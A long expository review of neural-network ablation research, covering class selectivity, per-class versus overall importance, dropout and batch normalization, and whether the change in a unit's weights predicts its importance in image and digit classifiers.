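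- Model selection means choosing the best training settings. Across 192 CIFAR-10 networks with 96 combinations of settings, the Spearman correlation between the area and test accuracy was 0.914. When the researchers drew 48 combinations at random, the one with the largest area was the best of the 48 in 13 per cent of draws, among the best five in 83 per cent and among the best ten in 98 per cent. A random choice would achieve about 2, 10 and 21 per cent.

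These are strong results for such a simple measure, but the settings could affect robustness and generalization separately. For example, some learning rates might produce networks that both generalize well and tolerate damage, without either property explaining the other.

A later competition addressed this problem with a rule that scores a measure by how much it reveals about generalization once the training settings are known. Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, applied the rule to 550 networks. They blended two images, or the activations the images produced, and recorded how each network's accuracy fell as the blending increased. On most of the tasks, this fall in accuracy predicted generalization better than the competition's winning entry. Blending also worked better than adding random noise. A network's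 robustness can therefore provide information about generalization that its training settings do not, but Schiff and colleagues did not test the ablation of units.

### Dropout and batch normalization

Dropout removes units at random during training. Morcos and colleagues argued that this keeps a network from relying on single directions, but only up to the dropout rate used in training. A network can protect a memorized label by storing the same information in several units, and it needs only enough copies to survive that rate. Suppose it keeps three copies, and each unit is removed independently with the same probability. All three copies disappear in 2.7 per cent of cases at a rate of 30 per cent, and in 34 per cent of cases at a rate of 70 per cent.

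The researchers tested this on MNIST with dropout rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent. Networks trained on true labels and networks trained on shuffled ones both lost little accuracy until the share of ablated units reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, accuracy fell much faster in the networks trained on shuffled labels. The networks trained on true labels were about equally robust at all three dropout rates, so their robustness did not come mainly from dropout.

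CIFAR-10 networks trained with batch normalization withstood ablation much better than networks trained without it, and their feature maps had lower class selectivity but higher mutual information. Both can be true because a unit that responds to several classes can have a low selectivity index and still carry a lot of information about the class. Without batch normalization, many feature maps were highly selective, and some never activated.

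### Zero or the mean

Morcos and colleagues set activations to zero in all these ablations. They had also tried replacing the activation at each position of a feature map with its mean over the training images, which did significantly more damage to CIFAR-10 networks. Researchers who study language models usually expect the opposite. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes zero as the more aggressive choice, because later components depend on each earlier one's usual contribution to the running sum. Replacing that contribution with its mean keeps the sum closer to normal.

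ReLU probably explains much of the difference, because later layers have often received a zero from a ReLU unit during training. The Monarch unit in AlexNet, for example, had an activation of zero on more than 80 per cent of images. A map of mean activations may be unlike anything the network produces from a real image. But the mean did slightly less damage than zero in a few of the fully connected networks that Amjad and colleagues tested, so the result does not hold for all image classifiers.

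The choice between setting a unit to zero and setting it to its mean matters particularly for selective units. Suppose a unit has an activation of 9 on every image of one class and 0 on images of nine other, equally common classes. Setting it to zero changes its activation only on images of its own class. Setting it to its mean of 0.9 also adds a weak false signal on every image of the other nine classes.

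### Selectivity and importance

In their main test of selectivity, Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time in networks trained on true labels and measured the change in test loss. On MNIST, the Spearman correlation between a unit's selectivity and this change was 0.095, and many highly selective units could each be removed with almost no increase in loss. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective feature maps tended to increase the loss less. In the ImageNet network, selective feature maps were again no more important than unselective ones. Mutual information was also generally a poor predictor of importance, although the two seemed somewhat related in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

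Selectivity increased with depth in the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, while ablations did more damage in early layers than in later ones. These two trends can produce a negative correlation over the whole network even if more selective units are more important within every layer, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose three units in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and importances of 6, 7 and 8, while three units in a later layer have selectivities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and importances of 1, 2 and 3. The Spearman correlation is 1 within each layer but −0.54 over all six units.

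Morcos and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation for each layer separately. Early layers accounted for the vast majority of the negative correlation on CIFAR-10, and later layers showed no relation between selectivity and importance. Simpson's paradox cannot explain the result for later layers, because each correlation covers only units in the same layer.

Amjad and colleagues found a different relation within layers. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, on pictures of clothing and on CIFAR-10, and averaged their results over 35 or 50 networks of each kind. They ranked units by mutual information and by their own measure of selectivity, which is based on the class for which a unit's activations differ most from its activations overall, and then removed units from the top or bottom of the ranking. When they ranked all layers together, they confirmed that neither measure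 predicted importance well. When they ranked each layer separately, removing the most selective or informative units generally did the most damage, at least in ReLU networks. The relation was weaker with batch normalization, which Morcos and colleagues used in their convolutional networks.

In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) removed units one at a time from two fully connected layers of AlexNet and two of VGG-19, each with 4,096 units. In all four layers, removing more selective units tended to do less damage. The Spearman correlations between selectivity and damage were −0.43 and −0.09 in AlexNet, and −0.32 and −0.10 in VGG-19. A typical removal raised the loss by less than 0.1%. The researchers used only the five images of each class that the networks handled best, so the results may not hold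 for harder images.

Within a single layer, the relation between selectivity and importance can be positive, absent or negative. The studies differ in their networks, their measures of selectivity and whether they removed units one at a time or in groups, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. One cannot predict a unit's overall importance in a new network from its class selectivity.

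Morcos and colleagues also used weights to test indirectly whether selectivity predicts importance. Earlier work on pruning, which shrinks networks by removing units, had found that the L1 norm of a filter's weights predicts the damage done by removing it. They reasoned that if selectivity also predicted importance, it should correlate with the norm. They found no correlation in the ImageNet network and a negative one in the CIFAR-10 network. This test adds little to the ablation results, because two measures can each predict importance without being related to each other. For example, if importance were the sum of two independent quantities with equal variance, each would have a correlation of 0.71 with importance and zero with the other.

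Morcos and colleagues (2018) also did not test whether the norm predicted importance in their own networks, as Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* Later in 2018, Barrett and Morcos, who had both worked on the earlier study, returned to the question with Macke in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*. They asked what does predict importance if selectivity does not, and named the sum of a feature map's absolute weights as one of the best signals in the pruning literature.

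### Are selective units harmful?

Morcos and colleagues also suggested that highly selective units "may actually be *harmful*" to a network. They based this on the negative correlation on CIFAR-10 and on the finding that batch normalization, which helps networks perform well, made units less selective. Neither result shows that selective units are harmful. The negative correlation means that removing a more selective unit tends to reduce performance less, but it may still reduce it. Batch normalization changes many things about training, and lower selectivity may be a side effect rather than the reason it helps. The researchers called for further work on this question.

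The most direct evidence that selective units do harm would be a network that improves when one is removed. Kanda and colleagues found 597 units in the more selective half of one AlexNet layer whose removal improved the network, though only very slightly. When they removed many units at once, the networks that kept a mixture of selective and unselective units performed best. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) instead controlled selectivity during training.

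A unit can have a role that a person can name without being selective for a class. A unit that responds to wheels is easy to interpret, but it may have a low class selectivity index because cars, lorries and bicycles all have wheels. Morcos and colleagues stated that they had not measured selectivity for such features. Amjad and colleagues cite work by Ukita in which removing early-layer filters that respond to edges at a particular angle did more damage than removing unselective filters. Feature selectivity may therefore predict importance even where class selectivity does not.

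In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a DeepMind blog post about the research, Morcos and Barrett (2018) blurred this distinction. They treated selective units as the easily interpretable ones and said that "cat neurons" were no more important than confusing ones. The experiments support that statement for units that respond mainly to one class, but not for interpretable units in general. Chen and colleagues go further, describing the contribution of interpretable units to overall performance as statistically insignificant. The 2018 experiments did not show that either. They found that selective units were no more important than others, which does not mean that selective units were unimportant.

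Measuring importance over all classes also makes selective units look less important. If a unit is active for only one of ten equally common classes, setting it to zero can change the network's predictions only on inputs from that class, so overall accuracy can fall by at most 10 percentage points. With 1,000 classes the limit is 0.1 points, even if the network can no longer recognize the class at all. The AlexNet units that Kanda and colleagues found harmful overall were useful for their own classes. Removing them typically raised the loss on their preferred classes and lowered it on the others.

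## Importance to one class and importance to the whole task

A network that sorts images into hundreds of classes can lose much of its ability to recognize one of them with little change in its overall accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) based their reply to Morcos and colleagues on this fact in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They agreed that removing a selective unit does little harm to overall accuracy, but found that it can severely reduce accuracy on a few classes.

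### The bed unit

Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet and the newer 18-layer ResNet18 on ImageNet and on Places, which has 1.6 million photographs of scenes in 365 classes. They removed one unit at a time by setting its weights and bias to zero, then measured accuracy on images not used in training (50 per class for ImageNet and 200 per class for Places).

Removing a unit gives a loss in accuracy for each class. Because every class has the same number of test images, the mean of these losses is the loss in overall accuracy, which measures the unit's overall importance. The largest loss, which the researchers call the max class accuracy drop, measures the unit's importance to the class that loses the most accuracy without it.

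In an AlexNet trained on Places, one unit in the last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. The network misclassified 46 more youth hostels and 30 more bedrooms, out of 73,000 test images. Averaged over all 365 classes, these losses lower overall accuracy by (23 + 15)/365, or about 0.1 points. The net effect of smaller losses and gains in other classes accounts for the rest of the fall.

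Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, but overall accuracy by only 0.14 points. Accuracy also fell for fountains and hot springs. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, yet removing any single unit in the three layers examined lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point. Some classes improved slightly when a unit was removed, but Zhou and colleagues saw no meaningful connection between those classes and what the unit responded to.

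Removing any unit changes some close decisions, so the largest of the 365 class losses will usually be above zero even if the unit has no particular role. Suppose a removal turns 2 per cent of the images in every class from right to wrong and another 2 per cent from wrong to right, at random. With 200 images per class, the largest class loss would typically be about 4 points. Chance might therefore explain many of the small losses, but not a loss of 23 or 50 points in classes that clearly match what the unit responds to.

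### Groups of units and random directions

To see how much a class depends on several units together, Zhou and colleagues removed units greedily, choosing at each step the one whose removal lowered accuracy on that class most. On average over all the classes in Places, removing five units from AlexNet's last convolutional layer lowered accuracy on the chosen class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference. The researchers seem to have used the same images to choose the units and to measure the drop in accuracy, which would exaggerate the drop somewhat.

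Zhou and colleagues also asked whether units are special, or whether removing any direction in a layer would hurt particular classes. If **a** is a layer's list of activations and **q** is a direction of length 1, removing that direction changes **a** to **a** − (**q**·**a**)**q**. Removing a single unit is the case where **q** is 1 for that unit and 0 for all others. They applied a random rotation to the layer, set one of the rotated coordinates to zero and rotated back, which removes a random mixture of units.

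In both AlexNet and ResNet18, removing a unit usually damaged the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did. It also did slightly more damage overall. The comparison is fair in one respect, because random directions remove as much activity on average as units do. For any complete set of perpendicular directions, the squares of the amounts removed add up to the same total. The activity that matters to a class is more concentrated in single units than in random mixtures of them.

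However, a random mixture is a weak baseline, and a well-chosen one might matter more to a class than any single unit. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) looked for such mixtures in ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. They estimated how much each unit raised or lowered the network's top score on 50,000 images, then trained a second network to find groups of units that tended to contribute together. The activity of these groups followed the classes more closely than the contributions of single units did, even though the method did not use class labels.

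### Batch normalization and dropout

How much a class depends on one unit also varies with the training method. Zhou and colleagues added batch normalization to all five convolutional layers of AlexNet and retrained it on Places. Overall accuracy stayed similar, but the largest accuracy losses for individual classes became smaller in every convolutional layer. This fits the finding by Morcos and colleagues that batch normalization makes units less selective. The comparison may not be exact, because setting a normalized unit's weights and bias to zero can leave it with a constant output.

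Dropout had a stronger effect. Randomly omitting half the units of the last convolutional layer during training greatly reduced the largest class loss for all the units in that layer, and far fewer units matched a concept a person could name. Class losses rose in the layer before it, as if the specialization had moved there. The network was also 2 points less accurate. A class can therefore depend heavily on one unit in one network and hardly at all on any single unit in another, even when both learned the same task from the same images.

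### What predicts each kind of importance

Zhou and colleagues compared both kinds of importance with four properties of a unit, including its class selectivity index, the L1 norm of its incoming weights, and its class correlation. Class correlation is the highest correlation between the unit's activation and the probability that the network gives to any one class.

The fourth, concept alignment, comes from a method called network dissection, which marks the parts of each image where a unit is most active and compares them with the parts that show a given concept, such as snow or a wheel. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover together. For example, if a unit is most active in 100 squares of an image, trees fill 300 squares and 40 squares are in both, the score is 40/360, or about 11 per cent. The unit's concept alignment is its highest score for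 any of 1,198 concepts.

The following table gives the direction of each relation in AlexNet trained on Places. (Zhou and colleagues count a loss as a negative change in accuracy, so where they report a positive correlation, units with higher values did less damage.)

| Units with higher | Overall loss | Largest class loss |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity | Smaller | Larger |
| Class correlation | Smaller | Larger |
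| Concept alignment | Smaller | Larger, but a weaker relation |
| L1 norm | Larger | Larger |

Whether the first three properties go with higher or lower importance thus depends on how one measures importance. This is possible because removing a selective unit can harm one class a lot, while removing a less selective unit can harm many classes a little. Suppose a single class loses 36.5 points when one unit is removed, and 73 classes lose 1 point each when another is removed. In a network with 365 classes, the first unit has an overall importance of 0.1 points and the second 0.2, but the largest class loss is 36.5 points for the first and 1 point for the second.

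These correlations pool all the network's units, so differences between layers may partly explain them, as they did in Morcos and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results.

Of the four properties, only the L1 norm was associated with greater importance on both measures, and it is also the only one that can be calculated without showing the network any images. Chen and colleagues write that none of the earlier ablation studies closest to theirs tested weight size, but Zhou and colleagues did test it for whole units.

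### Predicting the class that suffers most

Zhou and colleagues also tried to predict which class would lose the most accuracy when a unit was removed. They trained AlexNet on Places five times from different random starting weights. They then fitted a simple classifier on the units in the last convolutional layer of three of these networks. It predicted a unit's worst-affected class from the unit's selectivity for every class. They fitted two more classifiers using class correlations and concept scores, then tested all three on the other two networks.

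Class selectivity gave the right prediction for 38.1 per cent of units, class correlation for 38.3 per cent and concept alignment for 38.7 per cent. Averaging the three predictions gave 39.1 per cent. Random guessing among 365 classes would be right about 0.3 per cent of the time. AlexNet has 256 units in this layer, so the test covered 512 units. The best and worst of the four results differ by only five units, which is no real evidence that one property predicts better than another.

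This is a good result for a difficult target, since two similar classes, such as bedroom and youth hostel, may lose almost the same amount of accuracy. But the method predicts only which class loses the most accuracy, not how much it loses. It also requires labelled images, and the researchers had to ablate the units of three networks before they could make predictions for the other two.

### Snow, mountains, houses and trees

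Three members of the same team, with other colleagues, later studied how units combine to recognize a class. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined VGG-16, a smaller relative of VGG-19, trained on Places. They removed each of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by setting its output to zero. For each class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one damaged recognition of that class on the training images. They then removed groups of these units and measured the damage on other images, because choosing and testing units on the same images exaggerates the damage.

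The four most important units for recognizing ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Bau and colleagues measured how accurately the network told ski resorts from all other scenes, weighting the two groups equally, so random guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Units removed | Ski resort accuracy (two-way test) | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
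| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The two-way scores make the damage look smaller than the class losses that Zhou and colleagues reported, and the two measures are not comparable. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, scores of 81.4, 64.0 and 53.5 per cent mean it recognizes about 63, 28 and 7 per cent of ski resorts.

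The result for ski resorts was typical. When Bau and colleagues repeated the test for every class, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced average two-way accuracy to 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. In this layer, 20 units are therefore close to both necessary and sufficient for recognising a class.

But those 20 units also matter for other classes. Misclassifying every ski resort image would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points, so other scenes must account for at least 0.4 of the 0.7 points lost. Some overlap is unavoidable because picking the top four units for each of 365 classes takes 1,460 picks from only 512 units, an average of nearly three per unit.

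The units that ranked among the top four in importance for the most classes also matched a concept best. Units important to one class or none tended to match concepts less well. A unit that responds to snow, for example, can help classify many winter scenes. This may be why, in AlexNet, the largest class loss was more weakly related to concept alignment than to class selectivity.

Tzach, Meir and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced deep architecture pruning using single filter performance*, found a similar pattern without removing units one by one. They used VGG-11, an even smaller network in the same family, trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. They connected one of its middle layers directly to a new set of class scores, then silenced every connection to the scores except those from a single unit. On average, a unit in the tenth layer gave a strong signal for about 4.6 classes, and a unit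 in the fifth layer for about 11.5. Most units therefore support a small group of classes, and the groups are generally smaller in later layers.

### Choosing units before removing them

Ranking units by the damage their removal causes shows that a few units matter to a class, but not that they could have been identified by what they respond to. To show that, a researcher has to choose the units by their responses before removing them.

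Bau and colleagues studied a network that generates pictures of churches. They removed the 20 units whose activity best matched the trees in the pictures. The network then drew 53.3 per cent less tree area over 10,000 pictures, and where trees had disappeared, it filled in the walls and windows behind them.

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, ran a similar test on recognition. They used a version of AlexNet trained to tell images apart without class labels, and picked out the units that responded most to faces, bodies, scenes or written words. After adding a layer that predicts ImageNet classes, they removed one group at a time and recorded the loss for each of the 1,000 classes. The losses from removing different groups were nearly unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. For instance,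 removing the face units hurt different classes than removing the scene units. Because each group could contain many units, the experiment supports specialized groups more than specialized single units.

A unit's contribution to the output may be a better guide than its activation to how much it matters for recognizing a class. To stop ResNet-50 from recognizing a class, Melander and colleagues had to remove fewer units when they chose them by contribution than when they chose them by activation. Removing about 2 per cent of the units greatly reduced accuracy on black widow spiders and left other classes largely unaffected. Activation alone doesn't show whether a unit raises or lowers the score for a class, and a unit that is very active on pictures of spiders can lower the score for spiders.

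The evidence from transformers is more mixed. Melander and colleagues' method also worked on a vision transformer, but less well. In *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), removing connected groups of units that represent a concept lowered vision transformers' accuracy by 33.85 points, while removing the same number of random units lowered it by 0.81 points. But Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, point out that removing one neuron from CLIP, a network that matches images with text, reveals little because many others encode the same concept. Each neuron's effect through later layers was significant for fewer than 2 per cent of images, so neurons can be highly specialized even when no single one is necessary.

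Silencing neurons that respond strongly to a class does not always reduce accuracy most on that class. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) tested this on an audio transformer. Silencing 22 neurons that responded to both angry and happy speech lowered accuracy on those two emotions, while silencing random neurons had smaller, scattered effects. But when they silenced 26 neurons that responded to both classical music and jazz, the main effect was better recognition of country and pop.

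### How much disagreement is left

The two sets of measurements are compatible, because Morcos and colleagues did not measure losses on single classes, and Zhou and colleagues confirmed that class selectivity is a poor guide to overall importance. The two groups disagree mostly about what to conclude, since Morcos and colleagues had warned that studying highly selective units might be misleading. When there are hundreds of classes, low overall importance is not a good reason to ignore a unit. The bed unit can be removed to shrink the network with little loss of accuracy, but it still matters for understanding how the network recognizes bedrooms.

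Averaging over classes hides much less of the damage to any one class when a network has only ten classes. A drop of 23 points on one digit would lower overall accuracy by 2.3 points, which is easy to detect. Yet Morcos and colleagues could remove many highly selective units from their digit network with almost no increase in loss. Unless gains on other digits canceled the damage, those units were not important to any single digit. Either the network made little use of them, or other units carried the same information.

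## Change in a unit's incoming weights as a predictor of its importance

In a network with very few units, two units are unlikely to do the same job, so removing one can seriously harm performance. Meyes and colleagues (2019) compared each unit's incoming weights before and after training in such a network, and concluded that the units whose weights had changed most were the most important.

### What the digit network loses

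The network takes the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and has hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, ten class scores and no biases. Of its 15,980 weights, 15,680 connect the pixels to the first hidden layer. The trained network had an accuracy of 94.64 per cent. Meyes and colleagues then removed the units of the first hidden layer one at a time.

Removing unit 12 from the digit network lowered its accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, leaving it right about half the time. Removing unit 3 lowered accuracy by 25.4 points, and removing unit 6 by only 1.4. In the much larger networks that Zhou and colleagues studied, no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. The digit network is a good place to look for a predictor of importance because the differences between its units are far too large to be noise.

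The damage also differed between digits. Removing unit 19 hurt mostly one class. Without unit 3, accuracy on the digit 5 rose by 5.7 points even though overall accuracy fell by a quarter. If all ten digits are about equally common, the other nine must have lost about 29 points each on average. Accuracy on a class counts only the images that belong to it, so the network could have gained on 5s just by answering "5" more often, without getting better at telling them from other digits.

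### Comparing the weights before and after training

The way plain gradient descent updates weights gives good reason to expect a link between weight change and importance. One training image changes the weight from pixel i by −η·d·x, where η is the learning rate, x is the pixel's brightness and d is the rate at which the loss rises with the unit's weighted sum. For a ReLU unit, d is zero when the unit is inactive and small when its outgoing weights are small. Removing the unit also has little effect in these cases. A unit that rarely activates, or that has little effect on later layers, should therefore end training with nearly the same incoming weights it started with.

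Meyes and colleagues measured the change with the Mann-Whitney U test, a standard test of whether the values in one sample tend to be larger than those in another. For each unit, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take the unit's 784 incoming weights before training and the 784 after it.
2. Compare every weight in the first set with every weight in the second, which gives 614,656 pairs, and count the pairs in which the later weight is larger. This count is U.
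3. Compare U with 307,328, half of the pairs, which is the count one would expect if training had made no difference. For samples of this size the standard deviation of U is about 8,965, so z = (U − 307,328)/8,965.
4. Convert z into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this far from half if both sets came from the same distribution. A low p-value counts as a large change.

They then correlated the p-values with the accuracy lost when they removed each unit. If weight change predicts importance, removing units with low p-values should cause large drops in accuracy. After finding this pattern in the first network, they checked it on 400 units from 20 more networks and concluded that a unit's weight structure is enough to determine its importance for the task.

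The method needs no images after training, but it does need the initial weights, which usually aren't published with a network. If the network's designers have stated the distribution from which they drew those weights, a fresh sample from it would work almost as well, because the test does not match each initial weight to its trained value.

### What the test can and cannot detect

Ignoring which weight belongs to which pixel is also the test's main weakness. Only the overall level of the weights affects U, so some very large changes leave it unchanged. The table shows four possible changes to 784 weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. The last column gives the distance from initialization, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

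| What training does to the weights | Pairs in which the later weight is larger | z | p-value | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Raises each by 0.01 | 55.6% | 3.85 | 0.0001 | 0.28 |
| Shuffles them among the pixels | 50% | 0 | 1 | about 2 |
| Multiplies each by ten | about 50% | near 0 | usually above 0.05 | about 12.6 |

The test reliably detects only one of the four changes, a small one that raises every weight by a fifth of a standard deviation. In the last row, the weights become ten times as large and their spread grows from 0.05 to 0.5, but they stay centred on zero and the test barely detects the change.

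A useful unit may well change in the way the test misses. A unit that detects a vertical stroke needs positive weights along the stroke and negative weights on either side. Training would spread its weights out in both directions, and if the positive and negative changes balance, the p-value stays high.

The update rule may explain why the test finds anything at all. If black pixels count as 0 and white ones as 1, x is never negative, so a single image moves all of a unit's weights in the same direction or leaves them alone. The weights therefore drift upwards together if training mostly pushes the unit towards more activation, and downwards if it mostly pushes towards less. The test can detect such a drift. But a unit that training pushes up for some digits and down for others can change just as much without any overall drift, and it may be better at telling digits apart. The explanation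 also depends on how the pixels are coded, because if black is a negative number, one image can move different weights in opposite directions.

A p-value also depends on the number of weights. Each unit in the second hidden layer has only 20 incoming weights. If all of them rise by 0.2 standard deviations, z is about 0.6 and the p-value about 0.54, while the same shift in a first-layer unit gives a p-value of 0.0001. Ranking units from both layers by p-value would put first-layer units ahead simply because they have more weights. The problem would be worse in VGG-19, where a filter has 27 weights in the first layer and 4,608 in the last convolutional layer. The same shift would give z values of about 0.7 and 9.4, respectively.

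All units in the first layer have 784 weights, so comparing them with each other is fair. But p-values compress the differences between the units that changed most. A z of 4 and a z of 9 both give a p-value of practically zero, although the second shift is more than twice as large. Pearson's coefficient would treat two such units as nearly identical, so it would mostly measure the difference between units that changed and units that did not. Using z itself, or the share of pairs, would avoid this.

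The Mann-Whitney test assumes two independent samples, but a unit's weights after training depend on its weights before training. The p-value is therefore not a true probability here. It can still be used to rank units, but whether it falls above or below 0.05 does not prove whether a unit changed.

### Units whose weights hardly changed

Four of the 20 units in the first network, numbers 6, 11, 13 and 18, had weights that hardly changed. A ReLU unit that is inactive on every training image receives no gradient, so its weights stay the same unless something else in the training procedure changes them. Removing it also has no effect on test accuracy, provided it stays inactive on the test images. If these four units were inactive from the start, the predictor works for them, but only by identifying units that do nothing. A more direct way to find such units is to run some images through the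 network and look for activations of zero.

Unit 6 was not always inactive, so the simplest version of this explanation does not apply to it. Removing an always-inactive unit cannot change any prediction, but removing unit 6 lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, or 140 images in a test set of 10,000, so it was active on at least 140 images. It may still have been active only rarely, or have had small outgoing weights.

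A few nearly idle units can produce a sizable correlation. Suppose four units out of 20 have the four highest p-values and the four smallest losses, and the p-values of the other sixteen are unrelated to their losses. The Spearman correlation between p-value and loss would still average about −0.48. Checking more networks would not reveal this, because the expected coefficient is the same for 400 units if a fifth of them are nearly idle, and with that many units it would be far beyond what chance could produce. Leaving out the idle units would test whether the p-value still predicts the losses of the rest, which is what matters for explaining why removing unit 12 does so much more harm than removing unit 3.

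A unit can also be useless after its weights have changed from their initial values. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) describes an attack on single units in a small convolutional network with ReLU and batch normalization. The attack multiplied one unit's gradient by 100 during training. One of the attacked units died, with a sharp drop in its importance score but little change in the training loss. Another survived. The weights of the unit that died had changed by an unusually large amount, so a measure of weight change could rank the unit high just as it became unimportant.

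Ordinary training can similarly make a unit permanently inactive through one large step, and the unit's weights then keep the change from that step. According to *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026), one step of Adam, a widely used training algorithm, changes each weight by at most about the learning rate. When the changes line up with the inputs, the unit's weighted sum moves by about the learning rate times the number of inputs. With a learning rate of 0.001, that is about 3.1 for a unit with 3,136 inputs and 0.06 for a unit with 64. As this reasoning predicts, more units became permanently inactive in the layer with 3,136 inputs per unit, although the result covers only networks whose earlier layers stay fixed at random values.

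Weight decay, a common addition to training that steadily pulls weights towards zero, creates another exception because it shrinks a dead unit's weights even though the unit learns nothing. The Mann-Whitney test would mostly miss this shrinkage because the weights stay centred on zero, but their distance from initialization would grow. For the weights in the table above, that distance would approach 1.4, five times the distance in the row where every weight rises by 0.01.

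### Pairs of units, VGG-19 and recovery training

Meyes and colleagues also removed units of the digit network in pairs. If two units contribute independently, the drop in accuracy from removing both should be close to the sum of their separate drops. A larger drop suggests that each unit had partly compensated for the other's absence, and a smaller one suggests that removing either unit caused errors on some of the same images. For units 12 and 3, the sum is 69.9 points, which would leave the network right on about a quarter of the digits. No score computed from one unit's weights at a time can predict how the drop for a pair will differ from the sum. For example, the weights of two units that learned the same feature may both have changed a great deal, yet the network could lose either unit without much harm.

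In VGG-19, they removed groups of similar filters from one layer at a time. They concluded from the two networks that particular parts of a network represent the local and global structure of images, and that some of this information is redundant, which makes the network somewhat robust to damage. They did not test whether the change in a unit's incoming weights predicts its importance in VGG-19, so the evidence for this comes only from digit networks with 20 units in the first hidden layer.

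The last experiment retrained damaged networks to see how well they could recover. Retraining measures something different from ablation, and *Shannon observables* (Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) makes the difference exact by splitting the rise in loss after an ablation into two parts. The first is the information about the right answer that no other unit in the layer carries. The second arises because the later layers still have the weights that suited the intact network. Retraining the later layers can remove only the second part, while retraining the whole network can reduce both, because the surviving units can learn to carry the lost information. A unit may therefore be easy to replace even if removing it does great damage to the fixed network. The paper adds that the second part is typically positive in trained networks and may be the larger of the two, so a good part of the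 44.5 points lost with unit 12 could be due to later layers whose weights were fitted to its output.

### Distance from initialization

The most obvious alternative to the Mann-Whitney test is the distance between a unit's incoming weights and their initial values, shown in the last column of the table. It detects shifts, widening and rearrangement because it compares each weight with its own starting value. *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* (2018) calls this distance the unit's capacity, and calls the size of the unit's outgoing weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) its impact. Together, the two measures cover both incoming and outgoing weights, while the Mann-Whitney predictor covers only incoming weights. However, the paper used them to bound how well a whole network generalizes, not to predict the effect of ablating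 a unit.

Most other research on distance from initialization also concerns whole networks. *Generalization in Deep Networks* (2019) reports that the distance grows with the share of wrong labels in the training data. This fits with the work of Morcos and colleagues, whose memorizing networks depended more on single units. The paper also reports that the distance does not grow with the number of hidden units per layer, and even falls slightly, which makes it harder to compare units across networks of different widths. If the total distance stays the same while the number of units rises from 20 to 2,000, the typical distance per unit has to fall to a tenth, so a distance that is average for a unit in one network could be exceptional in another.

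In wide networks, the changes can be very small compared with the initial weights. *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function* (2020) demonstrates this by marking a network's initial weights with a mask in the shape of a letter. The letter remained visible throughout training and did not make training less successful. The initial pattern gradually disappeared only in unstable networks. The paper also suggests that groups of weights that happen to start out slightly more useful receive more of the training, which improves them further. If that is right, the units that change most are the ones that were useful early on, which would support the idea behind the predictor. However, the paper proposes this to explain why the final weights have a skewed distribution, and it does not test which units matter.

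The closest thing to a test comes from experiments on whole layers. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) took trained networks and reset one layer at a time to its initial weights, leaving the others unchanged. This undoes the layer's training without removing the layer. One of their networks, also an MNIST classifier, had three hidden layers of 256 units. Resetting the first layer greatly harmed its performance, but resetting any other layer had little effect.

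Zhang and colleagues then measured how far each layer had moved, using both the root-mean-square change and the largest change in any single weight. Neither measure had an obvious correlation with the damage from resetting the layer. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) summarises the results for larger image classifiers, where the later layers tended to change a lot but could still be reset to their initial weights without harm. Zhang and colleagues also mention many harmless resets of layers that had barely changed, as one would expect, so the distance is somewhat informative but not reliable enough to identify which layers can be reset without harm.

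A second experiment is stronger evidence against the idea that a unit is unimportant if its weights don't change. Zhang and colleagues gave a layer new random weights from the same distribution as its initial ones, instead of restoring the initial ones themselves. In the MNIST network, doing this to any layer reduced accuracy to chance. So the network depended heavily on its later layers, even though it could do without the changes training had made to them. Those layers apply a random transformation to their inputs, and the trained parts of the network had adapted to that particular transformation. A single unit could be important in the same way if it kept its random weights while the next layer learned to use its output.

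Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, repeated the resetting experiment on individual modules of an 18-layer ResNet, where a module is roughly one layer of weights. They measured each module's distance as the largest factor by which the change in its weights could stretch an input. Again, this distance did not separate the modules that could be reset from those that could not.

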